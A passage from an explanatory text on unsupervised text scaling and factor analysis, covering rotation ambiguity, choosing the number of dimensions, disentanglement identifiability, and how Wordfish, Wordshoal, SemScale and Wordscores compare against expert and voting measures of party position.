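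Rotating the axes does change their interpretation. If the features are scores in vocabulary and arithmetic, the original axes describe two separate abilities. After the rotation, moving along one axis raises both scores, like a general ability, and moving along the other raises vocabulary and lowers arithmetic. According to Rohe and Zeng, Spearman was among those who objected to rotation on these grounds, and in 1956 Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the factors are normally distributed. The two axes Riesch named in the Irish speeches were also just one of infinitely many possible pairs.

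Rotating the axes does not change the distances between respondents, so a claim that two language models behave alike can still hold after a rotation. A claim that one of them scores high on the second factor may not, because rotation can change the scores on each factor.

Analysts usually choose a rotation that makes the factors easy to read. Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, keeps the axes at right angles and rotates them until the squared loadings on each factor vary as much as possible. A typical feature then has a large loading on one factor and loadings near zero on the others. In the example, the variances of the squared loadings add up to 0.135 for the original axes and 0.010 after the rotation, so varimax would return the original axes.

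Oblimin rotation allows the factors to correlate rather than keeping them at right angles, which suits correlated issues such as taxes and immigration. It reduces the number of features that load heavily on two factors at once. The analyst must also choose how strongly the factors may correlate.

Both methods leave the fit unchanged. They favor factors that each involve only a few features, a pattern Thurstone called simple structure. Some rotation will always come closest to this pattern, even if the factors in the population lack it, so tidy loadings are not by themselves evidence of simple structure in the population.

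Rohe and Zeng argue that varimax can recover the underlying factors as well as make them easier to interpret. James Clerk Maxwell proved that independent variables look the same from every angle only if they are normally distributed. If the factors are independent and have heavier tails than the normal distribution, a plot of the respondents shows what Thurstone called "radial streaks", and varimax aligns the axes with them. A factor that is zero for more than five-sixths of the rows always has such tails. Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and found these streaks, perhaps because most articles are unrelated to most topics.

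Under these conditions the rotation is an estimate of something real, but the researcher has to assume or check them. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) gives a number of rows sufficient for varimax to recover the rotation. That number rises with the number of factors and grows without limit as the factors approach a normal distribution. A newspaper archive may well have enough rows, but a table of 30 language models probably won't.

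### Why the main dimension may be the wrong one

A one-dimensional model has no rotation to choose, yet it can still measure the wrong thing. The argument has three premises.

1. The model chooses positions that account for as much of the variation shared among the features as one dimension can.
2. The quantity that interests the researcher may account for less of this variation than something else does.
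3. Nothing in an unlabelled table indicates which variation interests the researcher.

The fitted dimension may therefore differ from the one the researcher wanted, and a good fit is not evidence that they match.

The claim about fitting needs a small qualification because methods measure variation differently. PCA adds up squared deviations, for example, while Wordfish uses a likelihood in which frequent words carry more weight. Something other than the intended dimension can account for more of the variation, as topic did over position in several collections of speeches, but whether it does is an empirical question for each collection. "Unsupervised" means that nothing in the table indicates which dimension is intended.

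Suppose that each text has a topic score T with a variance of 9 and a stance score S with a variance of 1, and that the two are uncorrelated. An analyst observes two features, T + S and T − S. Each has a variance of 10, and their covariance is 8. The first principal component is proportional to their sum, 2T, and accounts for 90 per cent of the variance. It does not depend on stance, although both features do. Two texts that take opposite stances on the same topic therefore receive the same score, and adding more texts would only make the measurement of topic more precise. The second component is proportional to S and would recover stance perfectly, but an analyst who fitted only one dimension would miss it.

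Topic (T) and stance (S) are often correlated, since parties talk more about the issues that suit them. If T and S correlate at 0.5, the first component correlates at more than 0.99 with topic and at 0.54 with stance. A researcher who compared the component's scores with an expert survey of stances could easily take the 0.54 as moderate evidence that the scores measure stance.

The choice of features also affects which dimension comes first. If one column measures topic with a variance of 9, and ten perfectly correlated columns measure stance with a variance of 1 each, then stance becomes the first component, with a variance of 10. In a questionnaire, the largest factor may simply be the subject with the most items.

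### Choosing the number of dimensions

Fitting more dimensions reduces the risk of missing the relevant one, but the analyst needs a rule for when to stop. Most rules use eigenvalues, which are the variances along the successive principal components. If an analyst standardises 20 features so that each has a variance of 1, the eigenvalues add up to 20 and average 1. The Kaiser criterion keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above 1, on the grounds that a component below that explains less variance than a single feature.

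Chance correlations make this rule keep too many factors. In random data with 50 respondents and 20 unrelated features, the largest eigenvalue is typically around 2.4, and with 500 respondents it is still about 1.4. In 1965 the psychologist John Horn proposed a correction called parallel analysis. The analyst generates many random tables of the same shape as the real one, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the leading factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones of the same rank. Some versions use the average of the random values, and others use a stricter cutoff, such as the 95th percentile. An invented case with 50 respondents and 20 features shows the difference.

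| Rank | Eigenvalue in the data | Typical eigenvalue in random data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The Kaiser criterion would keep at least four factors here, whereas parallel analysis keeps one.

Fit indices measure how closely a model with a given number of factors reproduces the observed correlations, usually with a penalty for extra parameters. Their cutoffs are conventions, and different indices can favour different numbers of factors. They can't determine the rotation in an exploratory analysis, because all rotations fit equally well. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher avoids this problem by specifying beforehand which loadings must be zero, since rotating the axes would generally make them non-zero. These restrictions have to come from theory or earlier data.

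Parallel analysis tests only whether a factor is larger than chance would produce. Topic, text length and a shared answer format can easily produce factors that pass, so the number of factors retained isn't the number of interesting ones.

Estimates are also less reliable when a table has few respondents and many features. With 30 respondents, the sample correlation between two unrelated features has a standard error of about 0.19. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and if all were unrelated, nine or ten of the correlations would lie beyond ±0.36 by chance. Two hundred features make 19,900 pairs, but 30 respondents can vary in at most 29 independent directions, so the table contains far less information than 200 independent features would. Factors estimated from such a table can change considerably when the analyst removes a few rows.

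In factor analyses of AI systems, each row is a model, and there may be only a few dozen of them. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so the effective number of rows is even smaller. Running more prompts measures each model better but doesn't add rows. A useful check is to repeat the analysis, leaving out one developer's models at a time, and see whether the same factors appear.

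### Dependent words and false precision

The standard errors from these models can make weak evidence look conclusive. Perry and Benoit (2017), in *Scaling Text with the Class Affinity Model*, give a striking example from a 1991 confidence debate in the Irish parliament. They labelled the prime minister's speech as government and those of two opposition leaders as opposition, then applied a standard classifier, naive Bayes, to the other 55 speeches. For each word, naive Bayes compares its probability in government speech (p₁) with its probability in opposition speech (p₂), and adds up the evidence:

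log odds = sum over words of count × log(p₁/p₂)

The median size of the log odds was 197.8, which implies a probability of misclassification below 1 in 10⁸⁵, even though the speeches often included points for both sides. Longer speeches also tended to have more extreme log odds. The formula treats every word as independent evidence, so pasting in a second copy of a speech would double the log odds without adding any information.

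Wordfish is unsupervised but makes the same independence assumption as naive Bayes, which is supervised. Its separate term for length keeps longer texts from receiving more extreme positions, but they still receive smaller standard errors. IRT has a similar weakness because it assumes that a respondent's answers are independent once the latent position is known. Ten questions about one reading passage violate this assumption if a respondent who misreads the passage gets most of them wrong.

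Perry and Benoit estimated standard errors for their own model with a block bootstrap that resampled whole sentences. This corrects for repetition within sentences, but not for a theme that runs through several paragraphs. No standard error of this kind includes uncertainty about whether the dimension is topic or stance.

### An impossibility theorem

Neural networks can learn latent dimensions that relate to the data in much more complicated ways than the products in Wordfish or factor analysis. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined whether such networks can find, without labels, the separate factors behind a set of images, such as an object's shape and position. A representation is disentangled if a change in one underlying factor changes only one of its dimensions.

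The theorem applies to two or more independent latent variables, z, that have a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z. The proof constructs such a function in four steps.

1. Replace each latent variable with its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
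2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard normal variables have the same distribution after any rotation, but each new variable is now a mixture of all the old ones.
4. Reverse the conversions in steps 2 and 1.

For two uniform variables and a 45-degree rotation, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) after conversion to normal values, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) after conversion back to uniform values. Applying this procedure to every point yields two variables that are again uniform and independent.

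If one model generates images from z, another can generate the same images from f(z) by first inverting f. An algorithm that has only the images can't distinguish the two models, and a representation that is disentangled under one is entangled under the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that this holds even with infinite data.

Rohe and Zeng showed that varimax can recover factors that are not normally distributed. Their result is consistent with the theorem because they assume a linear model, while f in the theorem can be nonlinear. Assuming linearity rules out most of the alternatives.

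The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable method could exploit. To test existing methods, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections with known factors, using six methods, six settings for each and 50 random seeds. They then scored how well each model had separated the factors. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in the scores on average. Method and setting together explained 59 per cent, and the rest was due to the random seed.

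Without labels, an analyst also had no reliable way to identify the good runs. Scores that required no labels, such as how accurately a model reconstructed its images, showed no clear relation to disentanglement. When settings that had worked well on one dataset were used on another and judged by a different measure, they matched or beat a randomly chosen model only 54.9 per cent of the time. These were simple images with known factors, and text is unlikely to be easier.

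### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Later work looked for assumptions strong enough to rule out the equivalent solutions. A common approach uses an auxiliary variable, something the researcher observes about each data point besides its content. In *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019), this variable might be the time of an observation or, for video, the accompanying sound. The paper proves that models are unidentifiable if their latent distribution doesn't depend on such a variable, and that suitable dependence makes them identifiable.

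In a simple linear case, two independent normal factors both have a variance of 1 in condition A, but in condition B the variance of the first rises to 4. Axes turned by 45 degrees are uncorrelated in condition A, just like the true ones, but they correlate at 0.6 in condition B, where the true axes remain uncorrelated. A researcher who knows which data came from which condition can therefore reject the turned axes. The auxiliary variable that marks the condition might be the year for political texts or the type of prompt for AI outputs. The latent dimension itself needs no labels, but someone must record the conditions, and the factors must vary across them in the right way.

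Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, showed that such a variable is sometimes unnecessary. They assumed that the latent variables follow a mixture of normal distributions and that the function from latent variables to data consists of linear pieces, as in many neural networks. Their weakest result identifies the latent distribution up to an affine transformation (any combination of shifting, stretching, shearing and turning). This rules out the bending in the impossibility theorem, but the rotation problem from factor analysis remains. Further assumptions leave only the order, scale and origin of the dimensions undetermined.

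*On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) warns that ruling out the familiar counterexamples does not establish identifiability, since others may exist. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) still describes unsupervised disentanglement as generally unidentifiable without additional structure. Identifiability theorems also depend on assumptions that may not be possible to check from the data.

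### Recovering answers without an answer key

Crowdsourced labelling shows how much a single plausible assumption can achieve. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) treats people who label images, music or sentences as pupils taking a test with no answer key. The model has to estimate each annotator's ability, each item's difficulty and the correct answers from the labels alone.

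The method starts by treating the majority vote on each item as correct. It adjusts the estimates of ability and difficulty to fit those answers, uses the estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, and repeats the two steps. Votes from annotators who seem more able count for more, so the final answer can differ from the majority's.

The majority vote is necessary because nobody can tell from the labels alone whether the crowd is competent or systematically wrong. For yes-or-no labels, reversing every correct answer and changing the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probabilities of the observed labels unchanged. If an annotator has ability 1 and an item has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the annotator gives the correct answer, say "yes", with a probability of 73 per cent. In the reversed version, "no" is correct, the ability is −1 and the annotator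 is right 27 per cent of the time, so the probability of "yes" is still 73 per cent. Starting from the majority vote selects the version in which the crowd is usually right.

Wullschleger and colleagues tested the method on six collections that also had expert answers. They fitted the same models with the expert answers as the key and compared the two sets of estimates. The estimates of annotator ability agreed closely on every collection except CIFAR10N, which has only three labels per image. Estimates of item difficulty agreed less consistently, discrimination was harder to recover, and the chance of guessing correctly was the hardest. This fits the pattern that a table supports coarse comparisons between respondents better than detailed claims about items.

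The inferred answers were modestly better than the majority vote where there was room for improvement. On a collection of photographs of lookalike animals, majority voting had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.81. The best IRT model, which also allowed for confusion between particular species, scored 0.85. IRT models had the highest F1 on four of the six collections, but only by small margins.

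These results depend on labelling tasks having a right answer that most people can be expected to recognise most of the time. If most annotators make the same mistake, it enters the answer key as the truth, and Wullschleger and colleagues note that annotators with valid minority views may receive low ability scores. A political or behavioural dimension usually has no counterpart to the majority vote, because agreement among texts doesn't show whether they share a stance, a topic or a style.

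## How well text scaling matches outside measures of political position

Political scientists validate the estimated positions by comparing them with outside measures, because the texts alone can't show whether a dimension reflects stance, topic or style. The usual measures are expert surveys, recorded votes in a legislature, and the judgments of people who read and code the texts.

### What agreement can show

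Researchers usually summarise agreement with a correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two measures match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the estimated positions and the outside measure follow a straight line. Spearman's compares only the rank orders, so a method scores 1 if it puts the parties in the same order as the outside measure, whatever the distances between them.

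A rank correlation for a single election is weak evidence because it covers so few parties. Five parties have 120 possible orders, and 14 of these correlate at 0.7 or more with the correct one, so a method that ordered the parties at random would score 0.7 or more about 12 per cent of the time. A high average over many elections is much less likely to arise by chance. However, parties tend to keep their order from one election to the next, so the elections aren't entirely separate tests.

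A large overall correlation can also come entirely from the difference between two parties. Suppose that members of one party average −1 on both a text scale and a voting scale, and members of the other average +1. Within each party, scores on each scale have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two scales are unrelated. The overall correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. In this example, the text scale identifies a member's party but not who is moderate within it. Calculating the correlation separately for each party would reveal this.

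Errors in the yardstick work in the other direction and make a good method look worse. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variance that isn't noise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If the text positions and the expert placements each have a reliability of 0.8, their observed correlation would be only 0.8 even if the underlying positions matched perfectly.

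The outside measures don't fully agree with one another either. *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2022) compared positions from manifestos with placements by experts and by party elites. On the left-right dimension, the elites and experts agreed more with each other than with the manifestos. On European integration, no source was clearly more valid than the others. Part of the gap may be real, since a manifesto contains what a party chose to promise at one election, while experts and politicians also know the party's reputation and its record in office. If so, even a text method that measured manifestos perfectly would differ somewhat from an expert survey.

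An outside measure can only test whether a text scale captures the dimension that it measures. A low correlation with left-right placements could mean that the scale is pure noise or that it accurately measures something else. A moderate correlation may mean only that the recovered dimension is related to the intended one, as with the topic score in the earlier example, which correlated at 0.54 with stance.

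### German and Danish manifestos

Slapin and Proksch applied Wordfish to the manifestos of German parties for the five federal elections from 1990 to 2005. Because all the elections were on one scale, they could track a party's movement over time as well as its distance from its rivals. They concluded that the estimated positions reflected changes in the German party system more accurately than existing time-series estimates. They also found that the words that best separated the parties had strong political connotations, which makes it less likely that the dimension reflected style. The positions changed little when they varied the selection of documents.

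Checking whether estimated positions moved with the party system is a fairly weak test, because someone who knows a country's history can often find a plausible reason for a party's movement. Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues (2015) provide a more systematic test in *Computers, coders, and voters*. They used both Wordfish and the supervised method Wordscores to estimate positions from 42 German manifestos from nine elections between 1980 and 2009, and 212 Danish manifestos from 24 elections between 1945 and 2007.

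They compared the results with three measures of left-right position. The first was an expert ranking of the parties. The second used Eurobarometer surveys, in which voters place themselves on a left-right scale from 1 to 10, and gave each party the average position of the people who intended to vote for it. The third was the Manifesto Project's "Rile" (right-left) index, which uses human coding of the manifestos to compare 13 policy categories designated right-wing with 13 designated left-wing. The average rank correlations were as follows.

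| Country | Yardstick | Wordfish | Wordscores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Manifesto Project | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Germany | Experts | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Germany | Voters | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Denmark | Manifesto Project | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Denmark | Experts | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Denmark | Voters | 0.1 | 0.8 |

In Germany, Wordfish did almost as well as Wordscores, which had been given the parties' positions at one election, but in Denmark it did little better than chance. The Danish manifestos evidently contained left-right information, since Wordscores extracted it from the same texts, but Wordfish picked up other differences. Wordscores started from expert placements of the parties at the 1947 and 1975 elections and used them to identify the relevant differences in vocabulary. Hjorth and colleagues left the reference texts out of the comparison so that they would not inflate Wordscores' results.

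None of the three outside measures is ideal. The surveys measure the views of a party's supporters, which may differ from its programme, and the Manifesto Project's index comes from the same manifestos that the two methods scaled. Wordfish also had a small advantage, because Hjorth and colleagues chose whichever direction of its scale gave the higher average correlation. But the three measures have different weaknesses and give nearly the same result, so the contrast between the two countries is unlikely to be due to a flaw in any one of them.

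The collections differ most obviously in length, with the German manifestos averaging 10,306 words and the Danish ones 1,232. To test the effect of length, Hjorth and colleagues randomly sampled words from the German manifestos to make their average length comparable to that of the Danish ones, then reran the analysis. This removed roughly half of the German advantage. They attribute the other half to the more ideologically charged language of German manifestos.

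The estimate for length seems sounder than the explanation for the rest of the gap, because the experiment didn't manipulate or measure how ideological the language was. The Danish manifestos span 62 years and the German ones 29, and the Danish party system changed dramatically during that time, so changes in vocabulary and in the issues of the day may explain part of the gap. Denmark also averaged 8.2 manifestos per election against Germany's 4.7, which gives a method more ways to get the order wrong. The estimate for length could also be too low, because a random sample of words from a long manifesto still draws on all of its chapters, whereas a party writing a short manifesto has to leave subjects out.

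Wordfish can work on short texts. Hjorth and colleagues cite an earlier study in which it placed Japanese parties correctly, judged against the Manifesto Project's measures, from fairly short manifestos. A single minimum word count for all countries would therefore be misleading.

### Scaling categories instead of words

Better features can also help an unsupervised method. *Scaling hand-coded political texts* uses counts of the Manifesto Project's 56 policy categories instead of word counts. Sentences for and against welfare spending fall into different categories, even if their wording is similar.

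The estimated positions correlated at 0.81 with expert left-right placements for 546 manifestos from Western democracies after 1972. For 759 manifestos from after 1990, which included post-communist countries, the correlation was 0.76. The Rile index, calculated from the same coding, correlated less strongly with the expert placements, at 0.67 and 0.64. In the Western set, the unsupervised positions shared 66 per cent of their variance with the expert placements, compared with 45 per cent for the index.

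The designers of the index chose its categories specifically to measure left and right, while the scaling model had no information about which categories belonged to which side. The weights it estimated still mostly agreed with the designers' choices. However, support for political authority and for constitutionalism, which the index counts as right-wing, did not behave as right-wing categories in the data, and support for expanding education did not behave as a left-wing one. Several categories left out of the index separated parties strongly, including favourable references to Marxist analysis on the left and opposition to multiculturalism on the right.

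However, the index matched the experts better in Hungary, Croatia, Bulgaria and Romania, where both measures had some of their poorest matches. The weights came from data pooled across countries, so a possible explanation is that the issues that separate left from right elsewhere combined differently in these four.

The method also worked with a coding scheme not designed to measure positions. The Comparative Agendas Project sorts sentences into 213 detailed topics, such as unemployment, illegal drugs and sports regulation, without recording whether the author is for or against anything. Scaling the topic counts in 56 Belgian and 56 Danish manifestos gave positions that correlated with expert placements at 0.74 in Belgium and 0.72 in Denmark. About a third of the topics helped distinguish left from right.

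A party's choice of subjects can carry information about its position, so differences in topic do not always distort text scaling. They interfere when authors choose their subjects for other reasons, such as a campaign event or a job in parliament.

The Danish figure is also much higher than the 0.2 that Wordfish achieved with words. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the topic study covers only 1994 to 2011 and correlates positions across elections, while Hjorth and colleagues went back to 1945 and averaged the rank correlations within elections. Still, the higher figure suggests that unsupervised scaling can work on texts as short as Danish manifestos. A few hundred categories that each appear fairly often may give a more stable table than thousands of words that mostly appear once or twice, although people have to code every sentence to produce those categories.

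### When the main difference is not ideological

*Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013) compares Wordfish results on two kinds of political text. The method recovered plausible ideological positions from German party platforms. When it was applied to press releases from US senators, the positions did not match the senators' ideology but did correspond to a measure of how they present themselves to voters. Some senators use press releases mainly to claim credit for money and projects in their states, while others use them to take positions on national policy.

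The recovered dimension matched an independent measure of senators' communication style, though it was a poor measure of how conservative they were. It is one of the better examples of an unsupervised method recovering a meaningful difference other than the one researchers usually want. Without the measure of style, an analyst comparing the estimated positions only with voting records would have seen a weak correlation and might have dismissed the positions as noise.

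Party platforms probably suit the method better because parties write them to set out their policies and distinguish themselves from their rivals, so ideology affects much of the text. A senator's press releases also cover many other things, including grants, visits and local events. Hjorth and colleagues note that Grimmer and Stewart pointed to the more ideologically charged vocabulary of German manifestos as one reason for the difference.

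Speeches in the European Parliament are an intermediate case. Proksch and Slapin found an unexpected dimension there, attitudes to European integration. They could recognise it because it was political and expert surveys already measured it. Without those survey measures, they would have had only the word lists and their own knowledge of the parties to identify it.

Voting records would be a poor benchmark for the Irish budget speeches discussed earlier, because members of the Irish parliament nearly always vote with their party. Their votes mostly separate the government from the opposition, a division Wordfish had already recovered. Expert surveys place whole parties, so they can't show whether two ministers argued differently in a particular debate. Lowe and Benoit (2013), in *Validating estimates of latent traits from textual data using human judgment*, therefore used systematic human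 judgments of the speeches themselves as the benchmark.

Comparing the model's estimates with readers' judgments of the same speeches can find errors that other comparisons would miss. If readers judge the two Sinn Féin speeches that Wordfish placed near the centre to be strongly against the budget, the model has failed to capture something in the text. If readers also find them moderate, the speeches differ from the party's reputation. A survey of party positions can't distinguish these cases, because it contains no information about the speeches.

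Human judgments, when used as a benchmark, have errors of their own. Readers who recognise a speaker may rely on what they know about the speaker's party, so it helps to remove names and other clues. Readers also need a question to answer, such as how strongly a speaker supports the budget, and that question fixes the dimension in advance. Their judgments can therefore test a proposed interpretation of a scale, but they can't rule out that another interpretation fits better.

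### Speech from many debates

Pooling a legislator's speeches over several years produces a long text, but it also makes differences in topic a bigger problem, because legislators specialise. An agriculture spokesperson talks mostly about farming and a health spokesperson mostly about hospitals, even if they belong to the same party and agree on everything.

If one of two colleagues says "cattle" 50 times for every mention of "patients", and the other does the reverse, the log odds ratio between them, from which Wordfish estimates distance, is log(50 × 50) = 7.8. Two opponents in a tax debate might differ only in that one says "relief" twice as often as "cuts" and the other does the reverse, for a log odds ratio of log(2 × 2) = 1.4. Since a one-dimensional model fits the largest shared variation, it will tend to put the colleagues at opposite ends and the opponents close together.

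Wordshoal, Lauderdale and Herzog's two-stage method, avoids this by fitting Wordfish to each debate separately. Everyone in a debate is nominally discussing the same subject, so differences in vocabulary are more likely to reflect disagreement about it. The second stage is a factor model of the resulting debate positions:

position of legislator i in debate j = mⱼ + bⱼθᵢ + error

Here θᵢ is the legislator's general position, mⱼ adjusts for who spoke in the debate, and bⱼ measures how closely the division in the debate follows the general division.

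The second stage has to do more than average legislators' positions across debates, because Wordfish can orient each debate's scale in either direction. In an invented example, four legislators speak in three debates.

| Legislator | Budget | Hospitals | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.7 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.3 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The budget and hospital debates divide the legislators in the same way, but the hospital scale is reversed. The fishing debate sets B and C, who might represent coastal constituencies, against the other two. Simple averages would be −0.37 for A, 0.37 for B, 0.30 for C and −0.30 for D, which puts A next to D although they are furthest apart in both the budget and hospital debates. The factor model gives b a positive value for the budget, a negative value for hospitals and a value near zero for fishing, and recovers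 the order A, B, C, D.

Wordshoal finds the division that recurs most consistently across debates. This removes much of the effect of who speaks on which subject, but the recurring division isn't necessarily ideological. If most of the debates in the example had been about fishing, harbours and coastal tourism, the main dimension would have separated coastal from inland legislators.

In the Irish parliament, the Dáil, Lauderdale and Herzog found that the main dimension of speech separated government from opposition, and that ministers had more extreme positions than the government's backbenchers. This pattern is more consistent with a scale of how actively speakers defend or attack the government than with a scale of ideology, since there is no particular reason for ministers to be further to the left or right than their own party colleagues. A second dimension separated the established opposition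 parties from the anti-establishment ones.

US senators vote against their party more often than Irish legislators do, so their votes can be used to check estimates for individual senators. Lauderdale and Herzog compared the positions estimated from speeches with scales based on recorded votes and on campaign donations, and found moderate correlations within each party. This is a harder test than an overall correlation, which can be high even if the scale only separates Democrats from Republicans. The result is good evidence that speeches contain some information about differences between senators of the same party.

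The parties overlapped more in their speeches than in their votes, and the gap in speeches responded more clearly to major political events. Some of the overlap may be error, because a senator's speeches on one bill are a small and noisy sample. But a senator can also express sympathy with an argument and then vote with the party, and a speech scale that reproduced the votes exactly would miss that difference.

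### Sensitivity to preprocessing

Agreement with an outside measure means less because it depends on how the analyst cleaned the text. Denny and Spirling considered seven common steps: removing punctuation, removing numbers, converting to lower case, stemming, removing stop words, adding short phrases as features, and dropping rare terms. Each step can be included or left out, which gives 2⁷ = 128 versions of the same collection. When they applied Wordfish to British party manifestos, the order of well-known Labour and Conservative manifestos depended on the version.

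Nanni and colleagues take the finding to show that Wordfish is highly sensitive even to removing punctuation or stop words, neither of which should change a text's political message. One possible reason is that very common words make up a large share of the counts, so a small stylistic difference in their use can outweigh larger differences in political vocabulary. Nanni and colleagues also cite two studies, one of them Denny and Spirling's, in which stemming harmed automatic scaling.

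The finding is compatible with Slapin and Proksch's report of robust positions. They varied the documents and the distributional assumptions but not the full range of preprocessing steps, and their German manifestos were long and ideologically distinct. When a strong political division affects thousands of words, removing some of those words will probably change the positions little. The risk is greater when the intended dimension is only slightly stronger than the others, because a change in the vocabulary may make a different dimension the strongest.

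Denny and Spirling also produced software that measures how much the distances between documents change under different combinations of preprocessing steps. It can show that a result is fragile, but not which version is right. An analyst with an expert survey could try all 128 versions and keep the one that correlates best with the survey. The survey would then have helped to choose the positions, much as labels do in supervised learning, so the same correlation would no longer be a fair test of them. To use the survey for both purposes, the analyst would have to choose the steps using some of the parties or elections and measure agreement on the rest.

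### Comparing meanings with SemScale

Nanni and colleagues' SemScale replaces word counts with word embeddings, which place *company* closer to *firm* than to *sunflower*. It represents each text by combining the embeddings of its words, then measures the similarity of every pair of texts. The two least similar texts become the opposite ends of the scale. SemScale then spreads scores through the network of similarities until each remaining text has the average score of the others, weighted by its similarity to them.

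Suppose that text P is fixed at −1 and text Q at +1. Text A has a similarity of 0.6 to P, 0.2 to Q and 0.4 to text B. The figures for B are the mirror image, with 0.2 to P and 0.6 to Q. The score for A must then satisfy

A = (0.6 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × B)/(0.6 + 0.2 + 0.4)

The example is symmetrical, so B = −A, and the solution is A = −0.25 and B = 0.25. The procedure has no random steps, so it gives the same result every time.

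Nanni and colleagues compared SemScale with Wordfish on speeches from two terms of the European Parliament. They used speeches given in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish, with the official translations into the other four languages, and joined each national party's speeches into one text. SemScale identified party positions on European integration better than Wordfish did. More generally, they conclude only that methods based on meaning are "often better" at capturing known political dimensions.

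The five languages help check that the advantage doesn't depend on the grammar or vocabulary of one language, but they aren't five independent tests because the translations share the same content. The second parliamentary term adds more, since it contains speeches that the original study of Wordfish in the European Parliament had not used. The benchmark is also a limitation, because European integration is the dimension on which Ecker and colleagues found no clearly superior measure. A modest improvement in agreement with one set of expert placements might therefore partly reflect the peculiarities of those placements.

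Embeddings also solve only part of the problem with word counts. The 2019 version of the paper presented SemScale as a way to handle both similar positions expressed in different words and opposite positions expressed in similar words. The 2022 version presents it only as a way to handle different words with the same meaning. Combining the embeddings of individual words still gives nearly the same result for the two opposed sentences about migrants and crime. Even words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings, because people use them in the same contexts.

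Topic can also still dominate the scale. If the two least similar texts come from a party focused on fishing and a party focused on banking regulation, those subjects will define the ends of the scale. Nanni and colleagues also developed a version in which the analyst selects the two end texts, which gives the scale an intended meaning but requires some supervision. They also tried a smaller change, keeping Wordfish but counting groups of similar words instead of single words. *Debts* and *liabilities* can then share a column, and the analyst can still read the weights.

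Researchers also have to choose which embeddings to use. Nanni and colleagues trained one set on the parliamentary speeches and another on Wikipedia and other online text. They used the parliamentary set for their main results because it was generally more robust across languages, although the other set represented named people and organisations more precisely.

### Where agreement was good

Word-count methods work best on long manifestos in which parties set out competing programmes, and on the left-right dimension, which runs through many of the subjects in them. Positions on a narrower issue are harder to recover. *Estimating Party Positions on Immigration* (2017) uses 285 manifestos to compare several ways of placing parties on immigration, which need not follow the left-right division. Expert placements agreed well with those from people who coded the manifestos sentence by sentence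 or filled in a checklist about them. Wordfish, Wordscores and keyword counts gave poor or inconsistent results. Wordscores uses labelled texts, so the absence of labels can't be the whole explanation. A manifesto may devote only a page or two to immigration, and parties on both sides will use many of the same words.

Selecting texts on a single issue before scaling helps only if the texts are long enough and address the same question. The Bundestag speeches on migration in Riesch's unsuccessful 2025 test met neither condition. Riesch still considers models like Wordfish worth building on because their estimates often correlate strongly with the positions that authors express.

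Hjorth and colleagues recommend Wordscores when some positions are already known, and Wordfish when none are, provided the texts are long and their language is ideologically polarised. They caution that this advice may not apply in new settings. An analyst can check the length of the texts before starting, but it is much harder to tell whether the vocabulary is polarised along the intended dimension without outside information about where the authors stand. Even a few reliable placements are therefore worth collecting for an unsupervised analysis, because the analyst can leave them out of the estimation and use them to test the result.

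## Unsupervised scaling compared with classifiers trained on a chosen contrast

Wordscores recovered a left-right divide from the same Danish manifestos in which Wordfish had detected almost none, because Wordscores started from expert placements for two elections. Those placements determined which differences in vocabulary affected the scores.

The earlier example of topic (T) and stance (S) shows how labels do this. The two observed features were T + S and T − S, and PCA effectively added them, which cancelled stance. An analyst who knows the stance of some texts can instead run a regression, which subtracts the second feature from the first and halves the result. This cancels topic and recovers stance exactly. Both methods use the same table and differ only in the weights they give its columns.

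### Wordscores

*Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) scores each word by which reference texts use it, then scores each new text by the average score of its words.

The paper's example has two reference texts: A, with position −1, and B, with position +1. The word "choice" occurs 10 times per 10,000 words in A and 30 times in B. If we know only that an occurrence of "choice" came from one of these texts, the probability is 10/40 = 0.25 that it came from A and 0.75 that it came from B. The word's score is the expected position, 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = 0.5.

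An invented debate that uses only two different words illustrates the rest of the calculation. The government's reference speech has a score of +1 and the opposition's has a score of −1.

| | Share in government speech | Share in opposition speech | Word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "economy" | 80% | 30% | 0.45 |
| "scandal" | 20% | 70% | −0.56 |

A new speech that contains "economy" 60 times and "scandal" 40 times has a score of 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.56, or about 0.05. Raw scores always cluster near the middle because both sides use most of the same words. Even the government's reference speech would score only 0.25.

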